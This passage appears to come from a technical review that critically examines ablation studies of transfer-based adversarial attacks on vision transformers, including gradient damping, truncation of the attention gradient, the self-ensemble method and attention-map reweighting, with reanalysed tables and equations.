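|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Transformers | 80.3% | −2.5 | −1.0 | −8.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | Undefended CNNs | 54.1% | −5.4 | −2.4 | −8.6 |
| PiT-B | Transformers | 87.7% | −7.9 | −2.7 | −12.4 |
| PiT-B | Undefended CNNs | 78.0% | −9.7 | −5.8 | −15.1 |
| CaiT-S/24 | Transformers | 92.6% | −6.5 | +0.4 | −9.6 |
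| CaiT-S/24 | Undefended CNNs | 75.4% | −11.1 | +0.2 | −13.1 |
| Visformer-S | Transformers | 76.4% | −4.1 | +0.7 | −2.9 |
| Visformer-S | Undefended CNNs | 84.4% | −6.9 | −2.1 | −14.9 |

Omitting the MLP damping causes the largest loss in every row except Visformer-S against transformers, where omitting the attention damping causes a loss 1.2 points larger, a difference within sampling error. On defended convolutional networks, omitting the MLP damping causes losses of 7.7 to 15.6 points across the four surrogates.

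### Two problems with the ATT ablation

The undamped rows of the ATT ablation agree with plain MIM to within 0.4 points for every surrogate and group of targets. The rows with all three modules damped have the same results as ATT with guided patch dropping. The rise between the two sets of rows, which is 30.4 points on transformer targets with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, therefore combines the effects of damping and patch dropping.

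Patch dropping contributes much more on some surrogates than on others. On transformers, adding it to the complete gradient rule brought a gain of 2.9 points from ViT-B/16, which reached 77.4% without it, and 9.4 points from Visformer-S, which reached 67.0%. Its contribution could differ when the attack damps only one module.

The rows in between almost certainly include patch dropping too, since Ming and colleagues write that their ablations compare complete attack strategies. The gains from single modules are therefore hard to interpret. Damping the MLP alone appears to add 17.9 points on transformers with ViT-B/16, compared with 1.3 in TGR, but an unknown part of that gain comes from the dropped patches. A run with patch dropping and no damping would supply the missing baseline. Comparing the complete attack with the three versions that each omit one module avoids this problem, because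 all four drop patches.

The paper's conflicting labels are a more serious concern. Of these 96 success rates, 95 also appear in a second set of tables as results for three parts of ATT rather than three modules: reducing large token gradients, scaling all modules, and truncating the attention gradient in deep layers. The figures for MLP damping in the first set are labeled as truncation in the second. If the second set of labels were right, the drop in success rates would come from omitting truncation in deep attention layers and would not be evidence about MLPs.

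The module labels are more likely to be correct, and the comparisons below assume that they are. Ming and colleagues found that Visformer-S transferred best with no truncation, so its complete attack should not depend on truncation. Yet omitting the disputed component lowers transfer from Visformer-S to undefended convolutional networks by 14.9 points. That loss is much easier to explain if the component is MLP damping than if it is truncation.

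### Why the two readings can disagree

Damping one module can change whether damping another affects the attack, because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel value. Suppose the gradient at a pixel is the sum of a shared part worth +2 and two negative, surrogate-specific parts, one from attention and one from the MLP. Damping multiplies a module's part by 0.25. At pixel X, attention contributes −4 and the MLP −2, so the gradient becomes positive only when both are damped. At pixel Y, each contributes −1.5, so damping either one makes the gradient positive, and damping the other as well leaves the sign unchanged.

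| Modules damped | Total at pixel X | Total at pixel Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | −1 |
| Attention | −1 | +0.125 |
| MLP | −2.5 | +0.125 |
| Both | +0.5 | +1.25 |

A pixel moves in the direction that transfers only when the total is positive. At pixel X, this requires damping both modules, so damping either one alone has no apparent benefit, but the complete attack fails there if either is left undamped. At pixel Y, damping either module is enough, so each appears useful when tested alone, but leaving one undamped in the complete attack makes no difference.

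In TGR's results, damping the MLP helps more when other modules are damped too. It adds 1.3 points on transformers alone, about 2.2 when either attention or QKV is also damped, and 4.5 when both are. The gains from damping QKV and attention overlap, since damping QKV adds 9.1 points alone but only 2.6 when attention is also damped.

Wang, Mo and colleagues found a similar result for the MLP with the Skip Gradient Method, which does not trim tokens. Damping only the MLP branches of a vision transformer did not improve transfer, but damping attention alone did not give the best result either. They also report that the best damping factor for the MLP hardly changed with the factor for attention. An attacker could therefore tune the two factors separately, even though the benefit of damping the MLP may depend on whether attention is damped too.

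### Attention and QKV share a route

The overlap between attention and QKV follows from the equations of the block. Write $G_X$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to a quantity $X$. For a head with scores $S = QK^T/\sqrt{D_h}$ and output $Z' = AV$, the gradients at the queries, keys and values are

$$G_Q = \frac{G_S K}{\sqrt{D_h}}, \qquad G_K = \frac{G_S^{T} Q}{\sqrt{D_h}}, \qquad G_V = A^{T} G_{Z'}$$

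The queries and keys receive gradient only through the scores, and the scores receive it only through the attention weights. The values receive theirs directly from the head's output. If an attack multiplies the gradient by $a$ at the attention weights and by $q$ at QKV, the gradient that leaves the head towards the tokens is

$$q\Big[\,G_V (W^V)^{T} + a\big(G_Q (W^Q)^{T} + G_K (W^K)^{T}\big)\Big]$$

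Damping the gradient at the attention weights therefore also damps the gradient that reaches QKV. If $a$ is zero, as in the deep layers where ATT truncates attention, the query and key gradients vanish and the QKV factor affects only the value gradients. The table shows how TGR's scaling factors affect each route in a single block, before any tokens are deleted.

| Modules damped | Value route | Attention-weight route |
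|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Attention | 1 | 0.25 |
| QKV | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Attention and QKV | 0.75 | 0.1875 |

The QKV switch therefore never measures the effect of the values alone. Some of the 9.1 points that TGR gains from damping QKV probably come from weakening the attention-weight route, which would explain why the gain shrinks to 2.6 points when the attack already damps that route. A cleaner experiment would damp the gradient at the values but not at the queries or keys.

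ATT shows the same overlap with ViT-B/16. On transformers, damping QKV adds 10.0 points when only the MLP is already damped, but 1.7 when only attention is. Damping attention adds 11.5 points on top of the MLP and 3.3 on top of QKV. Both sides of each comparison include patch dropping, so patch dropping should not account for these differences.

The overlap between attention and QKV damping limits what we can infer from the large drop in transfer when MLP damping is omitted. When an attacker omits attention damping, QKV damping still suppresses part of the same gradient. No other damping acts directly on the MLP branch, so omitting MLP damping restores that branch's gradient in full. Omitting it can therefore reduce transfer more even if the MLP gradient contains less surrogate-specific signal.

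The strength of the QKV damping may also help explain why TGR and ATT disagree on ViT-B/16. In TGR, leaving out attention damping restores the attention-weight route from 0.1875 to 0.75 of its original strength. Stronger QKV damping would keep more of that route suppressed, so the omission would have less effect. Ming and colleagues tuned ATT's factors for each surrogate, so different settings could partly explain why the omission lowers results by 2.5 points in ATT and 8.7 in TGR. Patch dropping might also reduce some of the same overfitting as attention damping.

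### Comparing whole branches

A fairer test compares the two residual branches, treating attention and QKV as one unit. The published rows allow this. Restoring the whole attention branch leaves only the MLP damped, and restoring the MLP branch leaves attention and QKV damped. These are the losses in points from each complete attack on transformers:

| Attack | Surrogate | Attention branch restored | MLP branch restored |
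|---|---|---|---|
| TGR | ViT-B/16 | 18.6 | 4.5 |
| ATT | ViT-B/16 | 12.5 | 8.2 |
| ATT | PiT-B | 27.6 | 12.4 |
| ATT | CaiT-S/24 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| ATT | Visformer-S | 14.3 | 2.9 |

Restoring the attention branch now reduces transfer more than restoring the MLP branch on three of the four surrogates, and the results of the two attacks agree for ViT-B/16. Against undefended convolutional networks, the reduction is larger for the attention branch on all four surrogates, although the difference is only 0.3 points for CaiT-S/24. The evidence that attention gradient limits transfer is therefore stronger than it appears from the results for individual ATT modules. It still applies only to these particular edits, since both attacks change the attention branch in two places and the MLP branch in one.

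CaiT-S/24 is a partial exception. Damping only its MLPs gave 85.0% on transformers, compared with 82.8% for damping only its attention. Ming and colleagues suggest that MLPs contribute more to correct classification in deeper models, but they tested only one surrogate of that depth, and CaiT also introduces the class token at a different point from the others. The result may also reflect tuning. The QKV switch added only 3.4 points over MIM on CaiT, even with patch dropping, which could mean the chosen factor was mild. Running the same factors on every surrogate would separate the effects of architecture and settings.

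### When damping more modules makes transfer worse

TGR and ATT usually do best with all three modules damped, as does TESSER. In Guesmi and Shafique's ablation of TESSER, the success rate on transformers was 80.1% with only attention damped and 86.88% with all three modules damped. Pairs of modules that included the MLP helped most against robust models, which is consistent with ATT's large losses when MLP damping is removed. But TESSER builds on ATT, so its results do not independently confirm ATT's.

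Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) obtained the opposite result with a different rule in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization*. Their attack finds pairs of gradient channels that carry much of the same information, measured by correlation and mutual information, and scales down their gradients to no less than a tenth of the original. They apply the rule at QKV because that module governs how tokens interact, whereas an MLP processes each token separately.

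Applying the rule to QKV alone gave an average success rate of 57.93%. Also applying it to the MLP lowered the average to 46.37%, and adding the dropout layer that acts on the attention weights lowered it to 47.82%. The extra suppression may have removed more shared signal than surrogate-specific signal, or a rule designed for QKV channels may suit the other modules badly. In either case, damping the MLP helps TGR and ATT but not this rule, so a module's rank in an ablation depends on both what its gradient contains and how the attack edits it.

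## Experiments that treat shallow and deep layers differently

The full version of Adaptive Token Tuning (ATT) blocks the gradient through the attention weights in the deep layers, those nearest the output, and only weakens it in the shallow ones. Ming and colleagues claim that shallow layers use generic properties of attention, while deep layers use properties specific to the model. If they are right, the attention gradients of the last few blocks should contain an unusual amount of surrogate-specific signal, and an attacker should gain most by removing those gradients.

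### Where the claim about depth comes from

Ming and colleagues cite two works for the claim, but neither compares attention weights at different depths. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) predates transformers. It tested how well features that convolutional networks learn for one task serve another, not whether two networks trained for the same task have similar attention patterns. Naseer and colleagues (2021) examined the class tokens that leave each block rather than the attention weights inside it.

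The wording resembles that of Wei and colleagues, who also described attention as highly model-specific. They meant attention at every depth. In their eight-path test, attack success fell as they let gradients flow through attention in more groups of blocks. Guesmi and Shafique later wrote that prior studies had shown deep layers to encode more model-specific patterns, particularly in their attention maps. One of the three studies they cite is ATT, so their statement adds little independent support.

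The claim is still plausible, because networks trained on the same photographs probably need similar early features, such as edges and textures, but can combine them into a decision in many ways. However, this argument is about what the tokens contain, and two networks with similar early features could still distribute attention among their tokens differently.

### How hybrid truncation works

The attacker picks a cut-off layer $l'$ in a model with $L$ layers. During backpropagation, ATT multiplies the gradient at each module by a factor that depends on the module and on the side of the cut-off where the layer lies:

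| Gradient at | Layers 1 to $l'$ | Layers $l'+1$ to $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Damped | Set to zero |
| Query-key-value (QKV) module | Damped | Damped |
| MLP | Damped | Damped |

Ming and colleagues used the same damping factor for a given module in every layer where that factor is not zero. To choose the factors, they first brought the gradients of the three modules to roughly the same size, then set the factors so that the QKV and MLP gradients outweighed the attention gradient.

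In a truncated layer, gradient can still flow through the values in the attention module, as it does in the Pay No Attention attack. Truncating every layer therefore amounts to Pay No Attention with damping added at the other modules. If no layer is truncated, the attack damps the attention gradient in every layer without blocking it. Moving the cut-off shifts the attack between these two extremes.

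### What the depth curves show

Ming and colleagues varied the number of truncated layers on all four surrogates and plotted the average success rate. The table gives the limits of the plotted axes, so the differences between settings cannot exceed the values in the last column.

| Surrogate | Plotted success rates lie between | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 59.8% and 60.7% | 0.9 points |
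| PiT-B | 74.2% and 74.8% | 0.6 points |
| CaiT-S/24 | 74.6% and 76.2% | 1.6 points |
| Visformer-S | 63.3% and 64.3% | 1.0 points |

Three of the surrogates did best with some truncation, and Visformer-S did best with none. The curves probably average over all fourteen black-box targets without patch dropping, because that average is 60.7% for ViT-B/16 and 74.8% for PiT-B when calculated from the main results.

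The standard error of one such average is about 1.1 points on 1,000 images if the targets' outcomes have a correlation of 0.5. That figure is too pessimistic for comparing two cut-offs, because both attacks start from the same images. Suppose that moving the cut-off changes the outcome on 6% of images for each target, and that these changes have a correlation of 0.2 between targets. The difference between two cut-offs then has a standard error of

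$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06}{1000}} \times \sqrt{\frac{1 + 13 \times 0.2}{14}} \approx 0.004$$

or 0.4 points. A gap of 0.9 points would look convincing if the researchers had compared only two settings. But ViT-B/16 allows 13 settings, from 0 truncated layers to 12. If all 13 were equally good and had independent errors, the gap between the luckiest and the unluckiest would average about 0.9 points, which is the full height of the plot.

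Neighbouring cut-offs produce similar images and share much of their error, so chance alone would probably produce a smaller gap than that. The cut-off may still have a small real effect on ViT-B/16 and PiT-B, and the wider spread on CaiT-S/24 is harder to attribute to chance. Ming and colleagues report no error bars because they consider the uncertainty in transfer attacks small. It is small compared with ATT's overall gains, but not compared with the effect of the cut-off. They also chose each cut-off by its success rate, which slightly inflates the result for the chosen setting.

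The gradient through deep attention may still harm transfer, even though the depth curves are flat. Pay No Attention improved on the momentum attack, MIM, by 12.9 points on transformers with ViT-B/16 as the source model, so blocking the gradient through attention helps considerably when the attack would otherwise leave it intact. The depth curves start from an attack that already damps this gradient in every layer, and truncation removes only what is left. Once the gradient is damped, the depth at which an attacker truncates it seems to matter little.

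The results from Visformer-S fit this reading. Ming and colleagues explain that the model is shallow, so scaling alone was enough to limit overfitting. But even a shallow model has a last layer, and if attention near the output were specific to the model, blocking its gradient there should still help. Pay No Attention, which blocks attention gradients in every layer without first scaling them down, did improve transfer from Visformer-S, so scaling had probably already provided that benefit in Ming and colleagues' experiments.

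The experiment also cannot separate depth from the number of layers closed, because it always closes layers from the output downwards and never compares the last four layers with the first four. A curve that peaks at four closed layers could mean that deep attention is specific to the surrogate, or that four is about the right number to close at any depth. Closing the same number of layers at the bottom would test the claim directly, provided that each version removed a similar amount of gradient at the pixels.

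### Adjusting each layer by its neighbour

ATT has another rule that links layers. It halves the largest token gradient in each channel, and it adjusts that factor by comparing how much the gradients vary in adjacent layers. If $\Phi_l$ is the variance of a module's token gradients in layer $l$, the factor is

$$\gamma + \lambda\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{\Phi_l}{\Phi_{l+1}}}\right)$$

with γ at 0.5 and λ at 0.01 in the published attack. Backpropagation reaches layer $l+1$ first. If the variance grows on the way back to layer $l$, the factor drops below 0.5 and ATT reduces the largest gradient a little more. The purpose is to keep the variance from changing abruptly between layers.

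At the published settings, the adjustment is tiny. If layer $l$ has four times the variance of layer $l+1$, the square root of the ratio is 2 and the factor falls from 0.50 to 0.49. The factor would reach zero only if the variance grew 2,601-fold in a single layer. Typical changes are probably far smaller than fourfold. Zhang and colleagues measured a 9.5-fold rise across eight blocks, or about 1.3-fold per block, which gives a factor of 0.4985.

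Ming and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.5. Larger values made the variance smoother across layers, but smoother variance did not always improve transfer. They suggest that too much smoothing alters the gradient and loses information about features. The formula points to a more specific problem:

| Variance ratio $\Phi_l/\Phi_{l+1}$ | Factor at λ = 0.01 | Factor at λ = 0.1 | Factor at λ = 0.5 |
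|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.505 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.30 | −0.50 |

With λ at 0.5, a fourfold ratio sets the largest gradient to zero, which ATT was meant to avoid. A ninefold ratio reverses the gradient's sign, so the attack would push that token in the direction that lowers the surrogate's loss, unless the code prevents negative factors.

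In a separate comparison without truncation or patch dropping, the adjusted factor beat a fixed 0.5 on all four surrogates and all three groups of targets. The gains ranged from 0.6 to 3.8 percentage points and averaged 1.8. The largest gain was for attacks transferred from CaiT-S/24 to undefended convolutional networks, where the success rate rose from 62.7% to 66.5%.

Gains of that size are surprising for a rule that should usually change the factor by 2% or less. Perhaps a few layers have much larger variance ratios, for example where PiT-B pools its tokens, or the two versions differed in some other setting. A record of the factors the attack applied would settle this. Either way, the rule responds to changes in variance, not depth itself, so its success would not show that shallow or deep layers hold more of the shared signal.

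### Reading out a class token after every block

Naseer and colleagues approached depth from the opposite direction in 2021. Instead of suppressing gradient from deep layers, they gave the shallow and middle layers a direct say in the attack. An ordinary attack takes its loss from the class token after the last block, so earlier class tokens influence it only indirectly. In DeiT, the family of transformers they used, the class token has the same length after every block, and the model's final classifier can read it at any point. With $f_i$ as the $i$-th block and $g$ as the final normalisation and classifier, the prediction after block $k$ is

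$$F_k(x) = g\big(f_k(\cdots f_2(f_1(x)))\big)$$

A model with 12 blocks thus yields 12 classifiers. The attack, called a self-ensemble, adds the losses of all 12 and follows the gradient of the sum. It needs no extra training and hardly any extra time. MIM took 9.3 minutes to attack 5,000 images with DeiT-B in the ordinary way and 9.4 minutes with the self-ensemble.

In all three DeiT models, however, accuracy after each of blocks 1 to 6 was close to zero. The classifier was trained only on the last class token, so earlier tokens might contain class information in a form it could not use.

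To correct this mismatch, Naseer and colleagues added a small token refinement module after every block. It arranges the 196 patch tokens in their original 14 by 14 grid, applies a convolutional block and averages the result into a single vector. It then passes the class token through a linear layer, adds the two vectors and feeds the sum into the original classifier. They froze the rest of the model and trained these modules for one pass through the ImageNet training set. Average accuracy over the 12 classifiers rose by 12.4 points for DeiT-T, 15.2 for DeiT-S and 16.7 for DeiT-B, with the clearest improvement in the earlier blocks.

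### How much the extra readouts improve transfer

Naseer and colleagues tested the attacks on 5,000 images, using ten steps and changing each pixel by at most 16, the usual limit. The table gives the average success rates of the iterative attack without momentum against four convolutional networks and five transformers.

| Surrogate | Targets | Last class token only | Self-ensemble | Self-ensemble with refinement |
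|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | CNNs | 22.3% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| DeiT-T | Transformers | 48.4% | 49.8% | 60.7% |
| DeiT-S | CNNs | 25.1% | 27.3% | 39.4% |
| DeiT-S | Transformers | 52.7% | 57.4% | 69.2% |
| DeiT-B | CNNs | 25.6% | 32.6% | 49.3% |
| DeiT-B | Transformers | 45.7% | 55.9% | 70.2% |

Refinement contributed more than the self-ensemble in every row. With momentum, success rates from DeiT-B were higher. Refinement again contributed more on convolutional networks, where the self-ensemble raised the average from 45.4% to 55.3% and refinement then raised it to 71.2%. On transformers, the self-ensemble contributed more, raising the average from 65.4% to 76.6%, and refinement then raised it to 85.4%. With 5,000 images, the standard error of a single rate is at most 0.7 points, so these gains are too large to be due to chance.

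The complete attack also reduced the accuracy of DETR, a transformer built for a different task, locating objects in images. DETR scored 38.5 on a standard measure of detection accuracy with unaltered images, 22.9 with MIM images from DeiT-B, and 16.9 when the attack used the refined self-ensemble.

Without refinement, the self-ensemble was unreliable on the smallest model, DeiT-T. With momentum, the average on convolutional networks was 45.7% with or without the self-ensemble. With Auto-Attack, a combination of several strong attacks, the unrefined self-ensemble did worse than the ordinary version on all seven targets, while the refined one did better.

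The poor early classifiers may be part of the reason. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct class's score is $p_y - 1$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier assigns to that class. If the final classifier assigns the correct class a probability of 95% at the start of the attack, its derivative is −0.05. If an early classifier assigns it 0.1%, the derivative is −0.999, about 20 times as large. The sum can therefore initially give a lot of weight to classifiers whose predictions contain almost no information about the image.

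### Why it fails on models with few class tokens

The results do not carry over easily to other transformers. Wei and colleagues tested the self-ensemble on ViT-B/16, PiT-B, CaiT-S/24 and Visformer-S, leaving out refinement because it needs the ImageNet training set. Averaged over these surrogates, the self-ensemble raised the success rate of the plain iterative attack from 26.2% to 32.2% on transformers, but only from 14.2% to 15.0% on undefended convolutional networks.

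They attribute this to a shortage of class tokens. Of the four surrogates, only ViT-B/16 has a class token in every block. When a model has only one usable class token, the self-ensemble is the same as the ordinary attack.

Naseer and colleagues suggested averaging the patch tokens when a model has no class token, but this works only if the tokens keep the same length throughout the model. PiT-B lengthens its tokens with depth, so its final classifier cannot be applied to the earlier ones. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, posed the same problem because its blocks produce between 256 and 2,048 channels. Once they trained a layer to convert each block's output to the right length, transfer from ResNet-50 improved as well, though less than from DeiT-S. The weak results on PiT-B and Visformer-S therefore show that the method could not use their middle layers. They are not evidence that those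 layers lack shared signal. The approach has remained effective where class tokens are available, and Wang and colleagues still list it in their 2026 review among the methods that transfer strongly between transformers.

### Signal at every depth, or the benefit of averaging?

Naseer and colleagues conclude that ordinary attacks don't use helpful information in the earlier class tokens. They also found that images made with ordinary MIM fail to fool the surrogate's early blocks, whereas their own attack fools the intermediate classifiers as well as it fools the last one. But a gain from adding 12 losses could have other causes. Attacking several models at once improves transfer even if no model has better features than the others, because the errors specific to each model partly cancel. Using 12 classifiers within one model might have a similar but weaker effect.

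An experiment with three surrogates helps to separate these explanations. Naseer and colleagues attacked DeiT-T, DeiT-S and DeiT-B together, first through their final class tokens and then through all 36 refined classifiers. These are the average success rates with momentum on three convolutional networks, set beside the results from DeiT-B alone:

| Surrogates | Final class tokens only | Self-ensemble with refinement | Gain |
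|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | 48.3% | 74.5% | 26.2 points |
| DeiT-T, DeiT-S and DeiT-B | 66.5% | 80.4% | 14.0 points |

The gain is about half as large when the attack already averages over three models, which suggests that averaging explains part of it. The remaining gain is still substantial, and DeiT-B alone with refined readouts did better than the three models combined without them, so the extra readouts seem to help in a way that combining these three models does not.

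The self-ensemble favours short routes through the network, much as damping the residual branches does, and short routes might transfer better whatever information the early class tokens contain. A loss read after block $k$ sends its gradient back through only $k$ blocks, so gradients from all 12 losses pass through block 1 but only one passes through block 12. If the 12 losses contributed equally, the gradient would start 6.5 blocks from the pixels on average, instead of 12 with the final loss alone.

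Refinement adds convolutional parts trained on more than a million labelled images, so the attack's success could partly reflect what these parts learned. On DeiT-B with momentum, refinement added 15.9 points against convolutional targets and 8.7 against transformers. This difference would be expected if the added parts made the surrogate more like a convolutional network, but the transformer rates were also closer to 100% already and had less room to improve.

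Results from MLP-Mixer are evidence against giving the convolutional parts most of the credit. This model has no attention and mixes patches with MLPs instead. Naseer and colleagues used the average of its patch tokens as a class token. With momentum, the unrefined self-ensemble raised success on convolutional networks from 33.3% to 51.2%, and refinement added only 4 points. Reading out several depths can therefore help a great deal without new training. The gain was also larger than on any DeiT model. The study is therefore poor support for a claim about attention, because whatever makes the extra readouts useful is also present in a network without attention.

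Attacking one refined classifier at a time would show which depths carry transferable signal. If images made from the readout after block 4 alone fooled other models, shallow layers would hold useful signal. To test whether the gain comes from averaging several readouts rather than from using different depths, a researcher could train 12 different readouts on the last block and attack them together. Naseer and colleagues report neither comparison, so their results show that reading several depths works better than reading only the last one, but do not rank the depths.

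### Layer-by-layer evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work on individual layers has had mixed results, partly because researchers measured different things. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested attacks on DINOv2 ViT-S, a transformer trained without labels, that each disrupted the features at a single layer. The study kept the overall image distortion the same across attacks and measured the damage to classification and segmentation. Attacks on the last layer did the most damage, and attacks on the middle layers did the least.

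The experiment tested transfer between tasks rather than between models, so this ranking does not necessarily contradict the idea that deep layers are a poor source of transferable signal. Both tasks used the same DINOv2 network and read its last layer, so signal specific to that network would have helped the attack. The researchers found the last layer's advantage unsurprising for this reason.

*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) traces how an adversarial change spreads through ViT-B by comparing the tokens of clean and adversarial images at each layer. The change stayed local in layers 0 to 2 and spread widely in layers 3 to 8, where it reached 30% to 40% of neurons by one measure. It appeared earlier and more strongly in the MLPs than in the attention modules. This might lead an attacker to look beyond attention,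 though a change that grows quickly in one network may not do so in another.

Two attacks from 2026 use several depths at once. Both target models that process images together with text, and both try to make the altered image resemble a chosen target. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) matches the image to its target at several layers of the surrogate, and argues that the final layer alone underuses information that affects transfer. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) selects intermediate layers by the consistency of their gradients and tries to avoid neighbouring layers that duplicate each other. These choices agree with the self-ensemble results, as does Ren and colleagues' decision to change the forward pass at both shallow and deep layers (0, 1, 4, 9 and 11). None of these studies isolates the effect of the attention weights.

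*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) challenges the idea that attention is specific to the model. It trains a generator to make images whose internal features differ as much as possible from those of the originals, and argues that queries and keys are cleaner features than a block's output tokens and generalise better. But queries and keys determine the attention weights, whose gradient Pay No Attention discards. The two findings are compatible if models share the information in queries and keys but differ in how the softmax turns them into weights. A loss placed directly on a layer's queries and keys avoids that layer's softmax, whereas the gradient in an ordinary attack has to pass through the softmax to reach them.

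## Experiments that change the forward pass or aim at internal features

Damping or cutting a gradient does not change the surrogate's prediction. An attacker can also change the surrogate's forward pass while making the adversarial image, or keep it unchanged and compute the loss on an internal feature instead of the class scores.

### Dropping and reweighting attention maps

Ren and colleagues built on earlier evidence that a vision transformer can still classify well without a few of its attention modules. They dropped some modules at random while making adversarial images, repeated the experiment five times and tested the images on 13 models. Dropping a few modules raised the success rate above that of the momentum attack, MIM, but dropping many could lower it. Removing a module removes its value route, its attention-weight route and its contribution to the prediction, so the test cannot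 show which of the three had been hurting transfer.

Dropping a module discards all of its information, so they looked for a gentler change. Attention Map Diversification, one half of their Forward Propagation Refinement (FPR), multiplies each attention weight by a random number and applies the softmax again:

$$A' = \operatorname{softmax}(A \odot M)$$

The entries of $M$ lie between $1-d$ and $1+d$. On ViT-B, $d$ is 25, so these factors range from −24 to 26. The change is applied in blocks 0, 1, 4, 9 and 11, counting from 0, which include the first and last blocks of the network.

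The other half, Momentum Token Embedding, averages the outputs of all attention modules and MLPs over the steps of the attack. The table gives average success rates for attacks crafted on ViT-B and tested on six other transformers and six convolutional networks. The target models differ from those in the usual protocol, so these rates are not comparable with those in earlier sections.

| Attack (all include momentum) | Other transformers | CNNs |
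|---|---|---|
| MIM | 51.6% | 50.2% |
| Dropout of attention in the five blocks | 55.8% | 58.9% |
| Reweighting in the five blocks | 82.1% | 78.4% |
| Reweighting in all 12 blocks | 34.1% | 47.0% |
| Token averaging in the five blocks | 63.6% | 59.8% |
| Token averaging in all 12 blocks | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| FPR (reweighting in five blocks, averaging in all) | 84.7% | 83.8% |

### Does reweighting starve the attention gradient?

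Ren and colleagues argue that the reweighting also helps during the backward pass. In their account, a large $d$ spreads the softmax inputs widely and pushes the new weights towards 0 or 1, where the derivative of the softmax vanishes. This would stop gradients from flowing through the attention weights, an effect similar to that of Pay No Attention, which blocks those gradients by design.

Whether this happens depends on how the surrogate distributes its attention. If a token attends equally to all 197 tokens, each weight is about 0.005, and multiplying by a factor between −24 and 26 gives softmax inputs between −0.12 and 0.13. Since $e^{0.25} \approx 1.29$, the largest new weight is at most 29% above the smallest, so the row stays almost uniform and the softmax does not saturate.

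The softmax can saturate when a row is sharply peaked. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 and the other 196 share the rest. In about 30% of draws, the random factor for that token is above 11 and its new weight exceeds 99%. In about half of draws, the factor is negative or close to zero, and almost all the attention moves to the other tokens, which share it about equally. Even with the most favourable draw, a token needs an original weight of at least 0.2 to end up with half of the attention.

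The gradient still shrinks in flat rows, but for another reason. If $a'_{ij}$ is the gradient at the new weight $A'_{ij}$, the chain rule gives the gradient at the original weight:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial A_{ij}} = M_{ij}\,A'_{ij}\Big(a'_{ij} - \sum_k A'_{ik}\,a'_{ik}\Big)$$

In a flat row, $A'_{ij}$ is about 1/197 and $M_{ij}$ has an average size of 12.5, so the factor in front of the brackets averages about 0.06. The extra softmax therefore removes most of the gradient without any saturation. It also scrambles the signs of what remains, because 48% of the random factors are negative. Raising $d$ makes the factor larger, so stronger reweighting lets more gradient through in these rows, contrary to the saturation account.

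MIM averaged 50.9% over the 12 black-box targets. Completely blocking the attention gradient in the same five blocks, with the forward pass unchanged, raised the average to 60.6%, and reweighting raised it to 80.3%. If the effects simply add up, the loss of attention gradient accounts for at most a third of the gain from reweighting.

Pay No Attention stops the gradient through attention in all 12 blocks and improves transfer, whereas reweighting all 12 blocks transfers worse than MIM. The change to the forward pass must cause that harm, and it probably also causes most of the benefit when the attacker reweights only five blocks.

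The forward change could help in at least two ways. It could stop the attack from relying on attention patterns that only the surrogate has, or it could make the surrogate slightly different at every step, so that the attack works against many variants of the network. Replacing the attention in the same blocks with fixed, uniform weights would help to distinguish these explanations. If attacks made with fixed weights transferred as well as those made with random ones, the variation between steps would not matter.

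### Averaging tokens over the steps of the attack

Momentum Token Embedding keeps a running combination of each module's outputs. At step $t$ it replaces the output $E_t$ with

$$\hat E_t = \eta\,\hat E_{t-1} + s\,E_t$$

where $s$ is 0.8 and η is 0.3 on ViT-B. Ren and colleagues reason that the image is often near a poor local optimum during the attack, where the surrogate's tokens contain misleading information, and that earlier tokens correct for it.

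Besides smoothing a module's output, the formula changes its scale and its gradient. If the output hardly changes from step to step, the running version settles at $0.8/(1-0.3) = 1.14$ times the output's normal size, with 70% of it coming from the current image. Past outputs act as constants, so the derivative of the running version with respect to the current output is only $s = 0.8$. If the averaging happens before the skip connection is added, as the description suggests, the gradient through every attention and MLP branch therefore shrinks to 80% of its size. This is a mild form of the Skip Gradient Method, although the attack is described as changing only the forward pass.

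The damping probably explains little of the gain. In Ming and colleagues' experiments with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, the Skip Gradient Method added 9 points to MIM on transformers and nothing on convolutional networks, while token averaging added 26.8 and 29.4 points, respectively. An attack with $s = 0.8$ and $\eta = 0$ would show how much of the gain comes from rescaling the branches alone.

Token averaging treats attention modules and MLPs alike, yet it nearly matches the reweighting of attention maps on transformers and slightly beats it on convolutional networks. Large gains in transfer therefore do not require special treatment of the attention weights. The gains from the two techniques also overlap, since adding either one to the other yields 2.6 to 6.3 points, far less than each adds to MIM.

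FPR appears to overlap with variance tuning too, since combining the two reached 84.0% on transformers and 81.7% on convolutional networks, slightly less than FPR alone. Attacks that randomly transform the input image combined better with FPR. One that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image raised FPR's rate on convolutional networks from 83.8% to 89.9%, though it made almost no difference on transformers.

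### How much depends on the choice of blocks

Ren and colleagues report that FPR outperforms the best earlier attack by up to 7.0 points on average. That figure is for attacks that use ViT-B as the surrogate, averaged over the other 12 of their 13 targets. They also tested a version of FPR that reweights the same number of blocks, chosen at random. The table combines their separate averages for transformers and convolutional networks into one black-box average.

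| Surrogate | MIM | Best earlier attack | FPR, tuned blocks | FPR, random blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 50.9% | 77.3% | 84.3% | 69.2% |
| CaiT-S | 60.3% | 85.3% | 88.1% | 82.5% |
| PiT-T | 54.2% | 66.6% | 72.9% | 64.7% |
| DeiT-B | 72.2% | 87.2% | 90.2% | 87.7% |

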